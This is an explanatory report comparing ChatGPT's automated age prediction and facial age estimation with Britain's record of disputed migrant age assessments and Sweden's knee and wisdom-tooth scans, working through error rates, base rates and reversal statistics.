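# Automated age checks on AI services: error, burden of proof and harm, judged against the record of migrants' age disputes

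## What are automated age checks, and why compare them with disputes over migrants' ages?

Automated age checks are software systems that estimate or confirm a person's age so that a service can treat children and adults differently. Pornography sites use them, supermarkets have tried them at self-checkouts, and OpenAI began rolling one out in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in January 2026. Immigration officials have long had to judge people's ages without software. When someone claims asylum without papers and officials doubt the age given, the officials must decide whether to treat the person as a child or an adult. In Britain, statistics and court cases now show how often those decisions are wrong and what it takes to correct one.

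OpenAI's software may move an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year into a restricted version for teenagers if it revises its prediction of the user's age. OpenAI explains in a help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, that this can happen even to someone who gave a date of birth at sign-up. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and can undo the change with a selfie or an identity document. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* that adult subscribers complained of being stuck in the teenage version soon after the roll-out.

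A 16-year-old who lands at Dover without a passport can suffer the reverse mistake and be treated as an adult. Immigration officers interview new arrivals straight after a boat journey of seven to ten hours, and the interview typically lasts half an hour or less, according to the Baobab Centre's *2024 Age Dispute Report* (2025), which draws on the testimony of young asylum seekers. If officers think a teenager looks significantly over 18, they send the teenager to adult accommodation or immigration detention, according to the Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity.

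The comparison is useful because research on online checks has little on what happens after a mistake, which is the best-documented part of migrants' age disputes. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children. Of these, 52 discussed rights and access and only 25 discussed accuracy, error or fairness. The literature rarely identified who was responsible when a service wrongly shut a child out. The review also excluded 181 records on clinical, forensic and other non-digital assessments, such as X-rays of bones and teeth. That was reasonable for a review of digital checks, but it probably removed much of the research on migrants.

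### The kinds of check

*Age assurance* covers any method of establishing or estimating a person's age. Ma and colleagues found that authors use the narrower term "age verification" inconsistently, for document checks, algorithmic estimates, birth dates typed in by users, and access rules alone. Lawmakers keep adding duties that depend on these terms. Britain requires effective age assurance for pornography, Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media, and California will require operating systems to signal a user's age bracket by 2027.

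*Age verification*, in the strict sense, means confirming someone's age against a trusted record such as a passport. OpenAI does this where the law requires it. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, in Italy it uses an outside company, Persona, which may ask users for both an identity document and a live selfie.

*Facial age estimation* predicts age from a photograph of a face without identifying the person. Developers train a program on a very large number of photographs of people of known age. The program then converts a new photograph into numbers and returns an age within seconds, as Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, explains in *Facial age estimation* (2026). In some countries, ChatGPT users can prove they are adults with a live selfie alone. Persona then has no date of birth to pass on, so OpenAI receives a prediction instead.

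*Age inference* predicts age from how someone uses an account. ChatGPT's version, which OpenAI calls age prediction, draws on how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's help page adds the general topics of conversation. Accounts that seem to belong to children go into *teen mode*, the restricted version of an AI service. ChatGPT's teen mode has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

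Asking people their age is the weakest way to check it. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, does not accept this method for pornography sites, as Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*. Yet both ChatGPT and border officers start with a stated age, and other checks follow when a person or program flags it as doubtful.

A ChatGPT user can go through several of these checks in a row: a typed birth date, a prediction that contradicts it, a selfie, and perhaps a driving licence. The accuracy of one step is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole process. *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a technical blog post from Educated Guesswork, gives the example of government documents. Checking these documents establishes age almost perfectly, but roughly 9% of US adults have no valid driving licence, and those without another document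 are turned away, just as they would be by a bad estimate.

### Two errors with too many names

A decision about who is under 18 can go wrong in two ways. It can place someone under 18 among adults (*child treated as adult*) or someone aged 18 or over among children (*adult treated as child*). Statisticians have shorter labels for these errors, but writers in this field use them in opposite ways. One set of labels comes from an April 2025 Home Office report leaked to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

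| Where the term appears | Child treated as adult | Adult treated as child |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office guide, May 2026 | false positive | false negative |
| Leaked Home Office report, from Lighthouse Reports | false reject | false accept |
| Educated Guesswork | false accept | false reject |

One ministry thus has two names for the same error, and "false reject" in its leaked report means the opposite of "false reject" on the blog. This has an innocent explanation, because the terms depend on what is being tested or claimed. A "positive" is whatever the tester is looking for. The Home Office guide describes a test for being over 18, so a child who passes for an adult is a false positive. If ChatGPT's age prediction is described as a search for under-18s, the same child is a false negative. "Accept" and "reject" depend on what the person claims. An asylum seeker in an age dispute usually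 claims to be a child, so rejection means treatment as an adult, whereas a visitor to a pornography site claims to be an adult. Anyone who assumes that "false reject rate" means the same thing in both literatures will mistake children sent to adult accommodation for adults asked to show a passport.

### What an average error hides

Vendors and testers most often report *mean absolute error*, the average gap in years between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose three programs estimate the ages of the same five people.

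| Person | True age | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| Ben | 16 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| Chloe | 17 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| Dev | 19 | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| Eva | 24 | 26 | 22 | 24 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| **Wrong side of 18** | | nobody | Ben, Chloe, Dev | Chloe |

All three programs have the same average error of two years. Program A is wrong by two years for everyone but still classifies everyone correctly as a child or an adult, because it underestimates the children's ages and overestimates the adults'. Program B is wrong by two years in the opposite direction, so it classifies two children as adults and one adult as a child. Program C is exactly right four times out of five but estimates a 17-year-old's age as 27.

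Cases like Ben's are familiar. According to a 2026 government study cited by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, a system with an average error of one to two years can still take a 16-year-old for 18. Chloe's 27 is an invented extreme, but some errors are normally much larger than the average. In 2014 the US standards institute NIST found that the best program it tested had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. Its estimates were within five years of the true age for 67% of people and missed by more for the rest.

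*Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. One measures how close the estimates are to people's true ages, and the other measures how often a complete system puts people on the correct side of an age limit. For deciding who is under 18, the relevant figure is the share of people at each age whom the system puts on the wrong side.

Services try to protect themselves by setting a *challenge age* above the legal age and asking anyone estimated to be younger than it for more proof. For a legal age of 18, the challenge age is commonly 25. If Program B's operator sets it at 20, only Eva passes without further proof. Ben and Chloe no longer get through, but Dev, who is 19, has to show his passport. At 25, Eva has to show hers too. Program C still passes Chloe at either setting, because it estimates her age as 27.

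The proportion of adults among the people put in teen mode also depends on the *base rate*, the share of children among everyone the system checks. If a program checks 1,000 users, 100 of them children, and misjudges 5% of each group, it correctly identifies 95 children and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults. About a third of the people it puts in teen mode are then adults. If half of the 1,000 were children, the same program would correctly identify 475 of them and wrongly flag only 25 adults, who would make up 5% of the people in teen mode. Educated Guesswork works through the first calculation for a COVID test, and the arithmetic is the same for age.

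### What the two settings share

ChatGPT's teen protections end when a user turns 18, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. In Britain, whether an unaccompanied asylum seeker gets a child's care also depends on being under 18. In one case before the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to decisions about age, an Eritrean who arrived in March 2024 said he was born on 14 April 2007, which made him 16. The National Age Assessment Board, the Home Office body that assessed him, put his birth at 14 February 2005, which made him 19. The two dates are 26 months apart, which is less than the error of around two and a half years that the Home Office gives for even the best facial age estimation programs when used on people near 18.

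The Helen Bamber Foundation explains that many young people from Afghanistan, Sudan and Eritrea cannot produce a passport or birth certificate because they never had one, lost it, or had to travel on false papers. Without a document, there is no certain test of age. In *Assessing age* (2026), its instructions to staff, the Home Office accepts that no technique, or combination of techniques, is likely to determine a person's age precisely.

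An officer at Dover must still send the new arrival somewhere, and ChatGPT must still answer the next message with teen protections on or off. Both decisions therefore need a rule for unclear cases, and lawyers have terms for such rules. The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker accepts a fact. The *benefit of the doubt* resolves an uncertain case in a named party's favour, which in this field usually means treating the person as a child.

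British officers make an *initial age decision* at the border, a quick judgement based on appearance and demeanour. They may treat someone without documents as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's looks and behaviour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. If in doubt, they refer the person to a local authority as a child. Social workers there may carry out a *Merton-compliant assessment*, a fuller enquiry that follows standards the courts have set since a 2003 case against the London borough of Merton. OpenAI's much shorter rule is to default to the safer version of its service when it is not confident of someone's age. In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI ranked teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom where the three conflict.

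### Where the comparison strains

The worst OpenAI can do to an adult it misjudges is withhold part of a service, and that adult can use a competitor instead. The Home Office can detain people, who then have no such alternative. Adult migrants may also gain by passing for children, whereas teenage users may gain by passing for adults.

The two bodies also divide the work differently. Ma and colleagues break every age check into the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age and the decision that follows. When a ChatGPT user appeals against a prediction, they supply a selfie, Persona evaluates it, and OpenAI receives the resulting claim and switches the account. At the border, officers look at the person, judge their age and make the decision themselves, so it is easier to tell who made a mistake.

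Automated age checks can affect far more people than age assessments in the asylum system. In Britain, those assessments covered 6,420 people in the year to March 2026, or 7% of all asylum claimants, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when age prediction arrived in January 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis. If the software misjudged one user in a thousand, that would be 800,000 people, more than a hundred times the number assessed in the asylum system in a year. But a small caseload does not guarantee good decisions. Of the 1,885 people whom border officers judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, at least 17% were later found to be children.

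Automated age checks and decisions about migrants' ages differ in speed, but less than one might expect. A program returns an estimate in seconds and can revise it next month, while a Merton-compliant assessment involves interviews and a reasoned conclusion, and the Eritrean applicant waited almost a year from his arrival for the Board's decision. But the judgement that first sends someone to adult accommodation takes half an hour or less and, like facial age estimation, is based on how the person looks.

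The Home Office now intends to use such a program at the border. It is testing facial age estimation throughout 2026 and aims to introduce it in 2027 as extra information for officers, who will still make the decision. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, treats the plan as a question of who controls access to child protection. To reassure the public, the Home Office points out that people already encounter the technology when they buy alcohol online, and it suggests that a margin like the retailer's challenge age could be used at the border. The margin works for retailers because a customer who looks under 25 can usually show a document. An asylum seeker whose age is in dispute has no such document, so an estimate below the cut-off leads to a social worker's assessment, and one above it may lead to being housed with adults.

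## How often are decisions about migrants' ages reversed?

According to Home Office figures, by April 2026 British social workers had reversed 57% of the adult decisions from the second half of 2025 that they had finished re-examining. These reversals made up 17% of all adult decisions from those six months. The gap between the two percentages depends on who gets a second assessment under the procedure.

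### From a doubted age to a decision

The procedure starts when the Home Office, or the council responsible for someone's care, doubts the age the person gives. Most of these people say they are children, though a few give an adult age and turn out to be younger. Anyone with clear and credible documents avoids the process. For the rest, the usual first step is the initial age decision, which border officers make quickly, based only on appearance and demeanour.

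The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) lists four possible outcomes. Officers can accept that the person is a child, record as an adult someone who has admitted being one and signed a statement of age, judge the person to be significantly over 18, or treat the person as a child for the time being and leave the question to social workers. The Home Office does not count the fourth outcome as a decision on age.

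A signed admission of being an adult is weaker evidence than it sounds. JRS UK (2026), a Jesuit refugee charity, reports that children sometimes say on arrival that they are adults because of coercion or misinformation. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who examines the Home Office's work, reported in 2025 that young people felt pressured into signing documents stating that they were adults, according to Dorling's article for the Helen Bamber Foundation, *First-ever Home Office data reveals hundreds of child refugees wrongly treated as adults*. The Home Office recorded 274 admissions between July 2025 and March 2026, but its count cannot show how many were false.

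Someone whom officers have placed among adults can also get a fuller assessment from social workers, but only if they refer themselves or a lawyer, a charity or accommodation staff refer them. HIAS+JCORE (2026), a Jewish charity that supports refugees, explains that the council must then deal with the case whatever the border officers decided. The council can accept the stated age without an assessment, assess the person itself, or pass the case to the National Age Assessment Board.

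The social workers consider the person's background, schooling, stage of development and ability to look after themselves, as well as how the person behaves with them. A brief enquiry takes hours. A full assessment takes up to six to eight weeks on average at a council and around four weeks at the Board, according to the Home Office. But some council staff said in NatCen's *Evaluation of the National Age Assessment Board (NAAB)* (2026), a study commissioned by the Home Office, that some of the Board's cases took several months from referral to the meeting that announces the result. NatCen interviewed a small number of officials and social workers, the last of them in December 2024, and no young people, so its study shows that long delays happened but not how common they were.

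Councils and the Board must consider significant new evidence that turns up after they decide. A court can also overrule them and determine the age itself. The Home Office statistics leave out court rulings, so the reversal figures cover only decisions by officers and social workers.

### Outcomes at the border and afterwards

Until recently, nobody could work out a reversal rate from the official statistics, because the Home Office counted assessments, not people. In an example from the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium's *Lost Childhoods* (2025), border officers judge 100 teenagers to be adults and councils later find all 100 to be children. The consortium says the statistics would record 200 disputes, 100 resolved as adults and 100 as children. A reader would conclude that half of the people in dispute were adults, when none were.

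The Home Office describes the old table a little differently. It says the table used each person's latest recorded date of birth, but it agrees that one person could appear more than once. It paused the series after June 2024 because of concerns about method and accuracy. The new series, which it published in May 2026, counts people all the way back to 2010. A separate table shows for the first time which body made each decision and what it decided:

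| Outcome, July 2025 to March 2026 | Initial age decisions | Council assessments | Board assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,179 (51%) | 484 (28%) | 53 (58%) |
| Child | 1,363 (32%) | 1,198 (68%) | 38 (42%) |
| Needs further assessment | 767 (18%) | 74 (4%) | not applicable |
| Still pending | 11 | 968 | 132 |
| Withdrawn or closed | not applicable | 378 | 65 |

The percentages leave out pending, withdrawn and closed cases. Border officers judged people to be adults almost twice as often as councils did. Also excluding the 767 people whom officers left for social workers to assess raises the share that officers judged to be adults to 62%.

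The Home Office warns against treating the gap between 51% and 28% as a measure of how harsh border officers are. It gives two reasons, and the stronger is that officers and social workers don't assess the same group of people. If 100 people arrived, the two could agree about every one of them and still report different rates. Officers might see that 45 are plainly adults, and those 45 accept the decision. The other 55 go on to social workers, who conclude that 15 of them are adults too. The officers' adult rate is then 45% and the social workers' is 27%, although they have not disagreed about anyone.

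The department's other reason is that officers work quickly, often with limited or incomplete information, while social workers usually have the time and expertise to consider much more. That makes the two kinds of decision hard to compare, but it is also a reason to expect officers to make more mistakes.

The Board's 58% needs the same care, because it rests on only 91 finished cases. Home Office staff told NatCen that councils typically sent the Board cases they lacked the resources or experience to resolve, especially complex ones that might end in legal challenge. According to the consortium, by March 2025 the Home Office had ordered one in seven of the Board's assessments even though the council had already accepted the person's stated age. Because the Board receives the most contested cases, it may find more people to be adults without being any stricter.

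The rules also affect the adult share. Across all types of assessment, 43% of the people first assessed in the year to March 2026 were adults according to their latest recorded date of birth. Since 2010 the annual figure has ranged from 64%, in the year to March 2011, to 26%, in the year to June 2022. For about half of the year to June 2022, a temporary rule let officers treat someone as an adult only on sufficient evidence that the person was 25 or older. The mix of arrivals was also changing, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

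### What happened to 1,885 people

The Home Office tracked the 3,720 people who had a first assessment between July and December 2025, of whom 1,885 were assessed as adults. By April 2026, 949 of the 1,885 had a second assessment on record and 936 did not. Social workers had found 326 of the 949 to be children and had yet to decide on 377. The second assessment had apparently confirmed the other 246 as adults.

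The reversal rate depends on what one does with the 377 and the 936:

| Assumption | Calculation | Share who were children |
|---|---|---|
| Count only reversals so far, against the whole group | 326 ÷ 1,885 | 17% |
| Count only people whose second assessment has finished | 326 ÷ (949 − 377) = 326 ÷ 572 | 57% |
| Assume the pending cases divide like the finished ones | (326 + 215) ÷ 1,885 | 29% |
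| Assume every pending case is a child | (326 + 377) ÷ 1,885 | 37% |

The Home Office's headline figure is 17%. This is roughly a minimum, because it counts all pending and unexamined cases as adults. The 57% covers only people who contested the decision and have had an answer. The 37% is the highest figure that the second assessments already under way could produce, and is the basis for Dorling's warning that the final number could be as high as 700 in six months.

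The 29% seems a sensible middle estimate if the pending cases are like the finished ones, but they may not be. A council can accept a stated age outright or settle an obvious case within hours, while a doubtful case takes weeks, so the first cases to finish are probably the clearest. This could bias the estimate in either direction, because a brief enquiry can settle the case of an obvious adult as easily as that of an obvious child. Councils also report outcomes to the Home Office with a delay, so some of the 377 may already have had a decision in April.

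Much less is known about the 936. The Home Office groups together people for whom nobody has requested another assessment, people whose next assessment is due but not yet on the system, and people whose further assessment was withdrawn or administratively closed. Many are probably adults who know that the officers were right. Others may be children who did not know they could ask again, or who had nobody to ask for them. The statistics don't show how many are children. For each tenth of the 936 who are, the number of children would rise by 94, and every share in the table that is measured against the whole group would rise by five percentage points.

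Dorling slightly overstates the role of border officials by attributing all 1,885 adult decisions to them. The Home Office's count covers first assessments of any type, including a council's assessment of someone who gave an adult age on arrival and later claimed to be a child. Border officers must still account for most of the group, because councils and the Board together judged only 537 people to be adults in the nine months to March 2026, and some of those assessments reviewed an earlier border decision.

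This group can't be compared with an earlier one because reversal data from before July 2025 are unavailable. A minister told MPs in June 2026 that this was because the Home Office had changed its computer system, according to the record published by the UK Parliament. The department plans to revise the reversal table, Age_D03, every August, and its *Immigration system statistics data tables* page lists an update to the age assessment datasets on 27 August 2026. The April figures are therefore a snapshot, and the table is the better source for the current count.

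### Who gets a second look

The Helen Bamber Foundation has collected its own figures for four years through freedom of information requests to councils. For 2025, 85 councils in England and Scotland reported 1,504 referrals of young people who said they were children but whom the Home Office had sent to adult accommodation or detention. The councils had decided 1,454 of these cases and found that at least 755 (52%) involved children.

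This is close to the 57% in the Home Office data, and pending cases hardly affect it, because the councils had decided 97% of the referrals. The charity's figures cover a full year of referrals, while the Home Office's follow people first assessed in the second half of that year, so adding them together would count some people twice.

The agreement between the two percentages gives some confidence in the records, but neither percentage is the error rate of border officers, because both include only people who reached a second assessment. Moray Council's *FOI Request* (2026), for example, replies to a request that asked how many people claiming to be children had been referred to children's services after the Home Office had assessed them as adults, and how many of those the council then accepted as, or assessed to be, under 18. Moray's answer was none. Such a count leaves out a 26-year-old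 who accepts the officers' decision and a 17-year-old who never finds help.

The 52% is probably too high as an error rate for border officers, because the referrals leave out adults who accept the decision. The 755 probably undercounts misjudged children, since some never get a referral. Dorling makes this last point, noting that some councils do not have the data or will not share it and that many children lack the support to challenge a decision.

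Campaigners have sometimes drawn conclusions that such figures cannot support. As Parliament prepared to debate the Illegal Migration Bill, several charities argued in a report that their data suggested "far, far fewer" adults were pretending to be children than the Home Office claimed, according to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law. Referral data cannot show this because it omits adults who falsely claimed to be children and gave up when officers disbelieved them.

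The charity figures don't show a clear trend either. Jha cites a report by three organisations that counted more than 1,300 children wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. That is about 72 a month, compared with 63 a month in 2025. The difference could reflect better decisions, fewer arrivals or different councils answering the requests.

Whether a person's age is reassessed can depend on access to a lawyer. Prison inspectors found that 21 people moved from the Manston processing centre to Tinsley House, an immigration removal centre, in the six months before their inspection had turned out to be children. They examined five cases closely, according to AVID's *HMIP report on Tinsley House IRC inspection, Manston, and UK-France Scheme*, a press release from a network of groups that visit people in detention. Officials had interviewed all five by video link, three of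 them in the early hours after a Channel crossing. In two cases, lawyers obtained face-to-face assessments, which established that both people were children. Without the lawyers, both might have stayed in the statistics as adults who were never reassessed.

A different kind of selection applies to people Britain plans to return to France under the two countries' agreement on small boats. ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations, relays a Guardian report, based on Home Office information, that 94 of 304 age disputes under the scheme over nine months ended with a finding that the person was a child. That is 31%, well below the 52% and 57% above. More adults may dispute their age when facing removal because they have more to gain. Unfinished cases among the 304, if there were any, may also have lowered the percentage. JRS UK wants the Home Office to refer everyone whose age it doubts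 to a council before any removal under the scheme. That would make the reassessed group more complete and its reversal rate easier to interpret.

### The inspector's sample

In an inspection that ran from July 2024 to February 2025, the Chief Inspector examined Home Office files for a sample of 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. In 29 of these, officers had treated the person as an adult and a council had later made its own decision. Councils found 22 of the 29 (76%) to be children.

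The sample is small, so even if inspectors drew the files at random, 22 out of 29 is compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 58% to 88%. The 29 are also a selected group, since they include only cases a council had decided. But the result is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of its approach. Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, summarises that description from the inspector's report: officers give the benefit of the doubt and question a claim to be a child only when the person seems significantly over 18. If officers did this consistently, the people they rejected would be well over 18, and social workers should rarely find that one of them was a child. In fact, councils disagreed with officers about most of the 29.

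According to Dorling, the inspector also reported that the Home Office still relied on generic physical characteristics to judge age, had left concerns about "perfunctory" visual assessments unaddressed for a decade, and held "patchy and unreliable" data. The poor data affect every reversal rate, because when a second assessment isn't recorded, the statistics still show the first decision.

In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the Home Office had accepted all eight of the inspector's recommendations, which concerned training, guidance, assurance, resources and communication (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). In September the inspector asked for evidence for a new inspection of how children are treated across the migration and borders system (ICIBI, *Call for Evidence*, 2026).

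### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal means that a second assessor disagreed with the first. It would prove a mistake only if the second assessor knew the person's true age, and usually nobody does. The problem is worst close to 18, because two careful people could easily disagree about whether someone is 17 or 18. In the year to June 2026, 83% of the 4,275 unaccompanied children who claimed asylum were 16 or 17, according to the Home Office's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026).

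The second judgement is still the better one, because social workers have more time and information. But they can also be wrong, and the effect on the figures depends on whether they mistake adults for children or children for adults. Nobody has measured how often they make either mistake, so the rates below are invented. They apply to the 572 people whose second assessments had finished, 326 of whom social workers judged to be children.

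| If social workers... | Real children among the 572 | As a share of all 1,885 |
|---|---|---|
| never make a mistake | 326 | 17% |
| misjudge one in ten children and one in ten adults | 336 | 18% |
| recognise every child but take three in ten adults for children | 221 | 12% |
| recognise every adult but take three in ten children for adults | 466 | 25% |

Assessors' mistakes nearly cancel out if they run equally in both directions, but they change the estimated number of real children a great deal if they run one way. An assessor who settles every doubtful case in the young person's favour will reverse some decisions that border officers got right, while one who is too sceptical will leave some of the officers' errors in place.

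Dorling describes the 326 as children "confirmed to have been incorrectly assessed". That is too strong as a statistical claim, although a council's finding does decide in practice whether the person receives a child's care. Even under the assumption most favourable to Home Office officers, that social workers wrongly accept three in ten adults as children, officials would still have treated 221 children as adults in six months. That figure counts no children among the 377 pending cases or the 936 people who had no second assessment. The Home Office has admitted that its policy results in errors, in response to legal challenges by children whom the authorities had wrongly prosecuted as adults.

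Reversal counts also don't show how large each mistake was. A reversed decision about a 14-year-old counts the same as one about someone a week short of 18, although mistaking a 14-year-old for an adult is a far worse misjudgement.

The opposite error, treating an adult as a child, is even harder to see. The Home Office's commentary gives a reversal rate only for people first judged to be adults. Someone whom officers accept as a child has no reason to ask for another assessment, so a correction depends on somebody else, such as the council providing care, raising doubts. About 320 people who were not judged to be adults at their first assessment had received a further decision by April 2026. Officers had probably treated many of them as children provisionally, and the Home Office does not count it as a reversal when such a person is later found to be an adult.

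Developers can measure the errors of facial age estimation directly by testing it on photographs of people of known age, so their error rates are not directly comparable with the Home Office's reversal rates. A count of successful appeals against an AI service's age checks would be much more like the Home Office's figure, and would also miss errors that nobody appealed. However, it would mostly reveal adults mistaken for minors, whereas at the border the person with the strongest reason to appeal is a child whom officers have placed among adults. An adult stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode has a strong reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult does not.

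## Did X-rays and scans of bones and teeth settle the question?

X-rays and scans of bones and teeth have not settled who is under 18, because people finish growing at very different ages. Bones and teeth develop in a known order and then stop, so an image of them looks like firmer evidence of age than a border officer's impression or a social worker's interviews. Many European countries use these images in asylum cases. Richter, Kvaal and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as securing the benefits that international law gives minors while preventing adults from taking rights reserved for children.

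### How the methods work

An expert grades how far a bone or tooth has developed, then compares that stage with records of people of known age. For the hand, the expert finds the closest match to the X-ray in an atlas that Greulich and Pyle published in 1959. In a growing child, the ends of the long bones are separate from the shafts and fuse to them as growth finishes. The wrist end of the radius, a forearm bone, fuses last.

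Dentists grade wisdom teeth in eight stages from A to H, and at stage H the root tip has closed. About one person in ten never develops wisdom teeth. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no X-rays, can show whether the lower end of the thigh bone has fused at the knee. It can also show the inner end of the collarbone, where a thin flake of bone forms late and takes years to join the rest. The person has to lie still, face down, for this scan, and in one study researchers could not grade 15% of the images.

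Scientists advising the Home Office compared all four methods in the Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee's *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age* (2023). Their figures for males show how badly the final stage lines up with 18:

| Body part | Age by which half of males have finished | Share finished at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and wrist (X-ray) | 18.7 | 28% |
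| Knee (MRI) | 18.7 | 25% |
| Wisdom tooth (X-ray) | 18.7 to 20.8, depending on the population | 3% to 30% |
| Collarbone (MRI) | about 23.5 | none observed before 21 |

The hand figures come from 119 Zurich boys whom researchers X-rayed on every birthday. More than a quarter had fully developed hand bones by the day they turned 18, so some had reached that stage at 17. Once the bones have fused, an expert cannot tell how long ago it happened. Full development therefore gives only a minimum age, the youngest at which researchers have observed it. For wisdom teeth, that minimum is about 14.

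Hand or knee bones that are still maturing do not prove that someone is a child either, since half of males still have them at age 18.7. Girls' bones mature earlier, and half of girls have fully mature knees by 17.3. A fully mature collarbone is good evidence of adulthood, but most people's collarbones are not fully mature until 25, so an immature one cannot distinguish a 19-year-old from a 17-year-old.

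The committee recommended combining tests of different body parts, but whether this protects children depends on how the results are combined. In the pooled studies it cites, 25% of males have a fully developed knee at 18 and 11% have a fully developed wisdom tooth. If the two develop independently, only 3% have both, while 33% have at least one. Requiring both before classing someone as an adult therefore protects children, but accepting either would class a third of males at that age as adults, more than either test would alone.

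### Sweden's rule

Sweden chose the rule that accepts either one. It received more than 240,000 asylum applications in 2014 and 2015, over 40,000 of them from people it registered as unaccompanied minors. In May 2016 the government told its National Board of Forensic Medicine (Rättsmedicinalverket) to set up medical age assessments. The agency began them in March 2017, according to *Sammanställning av kritiken mot medicinska åldersbedömningar år 2017 och framåt* (2019), a chronology of the criticism compiled by Barnens Asylrättscentrum, a children's asylum law centre.

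Two dentists independently examined an X-ray of the lower wisdom teeth, and two radiologists independently examined an MRI scan of the knee. Each recorded only whether the teeth or knee had reached the final stage of development. If a pair disagreed, the agency counted development as incomplete, which favoured the young person. It assessed anyone with a fully developed knee or wisdom tooth as 18 or over.

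The agency was issuing results while the evidence was still coming in. In July 2017 a German team published the largest study to date of a comparable knee method, which showed that most girls of 16 and 17 already had fully developed knees. In 2018 the agency began requiring both parts to be fully developed before it assessed a girl as an adult. By then it had tested 337 women and girls under the old rule.

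### Working back from the results

In *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures* (2018), Petter Mostad, a mathematician, and Fredrik Tamsen, a forensic doctor who had worked at the agency, tried to estimate how often the rule was wrong. They pointed out that the agency had not published a trial of the whole procedure on people of known age. They had only the agency's counts for 9,280 males tested in 2017.

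They worked backwards from these counts. They used published studies to estimate roughly when knees and teeth finish developing, allowing a wide margin, and made an even looser guess about the ages of the people tested. A computer then searched for the combinations of ages and growth rates that could have produced the 2017 results. The most useful clue was that a finished knee with an unfinished tooth was five times as common as the reverse. The agency had said that knees generally finish later than teeth, but the counts made sense only if knees finished a year or more earlier.

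The table compares their estimates with those the National Board of Forensic Medicine (2022) later published. It omits 1,934 males with at least one missing reading.

| Result of the two tests | Males in 2017 | Assessed as | Share under 18, Mostad and Tamsen | Share under 18, agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee and tooth finished | 4,176 | adult | 1% | 1–2% |
| Only knee finished | 1,735 | adult | 19% | 12% |
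| Only tooth finished | 348 | adult | 24% | 35% |
| Neither finished | 1,087 | child | 63% | 80% |

Mostad and Tamsen estimated that 15% of the males tested were children, and that the procedure classed about 33% of these children as adults and about 7% of the adults as children. By their estimate, about 550 of the 7,810 males assessed as adults were children. The agency could therefore be right about 93% of the males it called adults and still be wrong about one child in three, because most of those it tested were adults.

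The share of children classed as adults could be anywhere from 6% to 61%, and the number of children, estimated at 550, could be anywhere from 16 to 1,902. Mostad and Tamsen also had to assume that knees and teeth mature independently, and they did not adjust for differences between asylum seekers and the people in the published studies. Their paper is better evidence that the agency did not know its error rate than of what that rate was.

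Mostad and Tamsen estimate that about 410 of the 550 children wrongly classified as adults had only one finished part. Requiring both parts to be finished would have avoided these errors, but it would also have classified about 1,670 more adults as children.

German scientists who had developed a very similar knee method gave second opinions on 137 knees that the Swedish radiologists had judged to have finished growing, and disagreed about 75 of them. The cases came from private requests, so they are not a fair sample, but the result was still worrying. The agency re-examined its images to see whether its radiologists had applied the final stage wrongly (Rättsmedicinalverket, *Kvalitetsgranskning av knäbedömningar i medicinska åldersbedömningsärenden*, 2018). Mostad and Tamsen replied that this tested whether readings are consistent (reliability), not whether they lead to the right age (validity).

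Other critics criticised the evidence behind the programme. In *Åldersbedömningar*, Bring and Rönnegård (2018) accused the national health board, whose report had recommended knee scans, of departing from good scientific practice.

### The agency's answer and the official review

By 2022 the agency had rebuilt its model on 12 studies with about 21,000 observations. It now estimated that half of males have mature knees by 18.7 and mature wisdom teeth by 20.3, which agreed with its critics' view that knees usually mature first. It also estimated that only about 10% of boys aged 15 to 17 had at least one of the two mature, and so risked being assessed as adults, while men aged 18 to 20 had a 22% risk of being assessed as children.

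The 10% and the 33% partly describe different groups. The agency's 10% is for boys spread evenly across three years of age, and the youngest lower the average because few 15-year-olds have finished knees. For 17-year-olds alone, the agency estimated 20%. Mostad and Tamsen's 33% is for the boys whom the authorities had sent for testing. For a male aged 17.9, they put the chance of being classed as an adult at 52%. The rest of the gap is a disagreement over the readings, since their model implied that the agency's radiologists were calling knees finished about half a year earlier than the published studies would suggest.

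The agency also had to assume an age mix for its calculations, and it chose an even spread between 15 and 21. This made each person equally likely to be a child or an adult before the scan. The agency argued that it would be unreasonable to use the ages of past applicants, because other people's ages would then influence an individual's result. That is a fair objection, but even odds are also an assumption about the applicant. If 15% of those tested were children, as Mostad and Tamsen estimated, the agency's figures would understate how often adult verdicts were right and overstate how often child verdicts were right.

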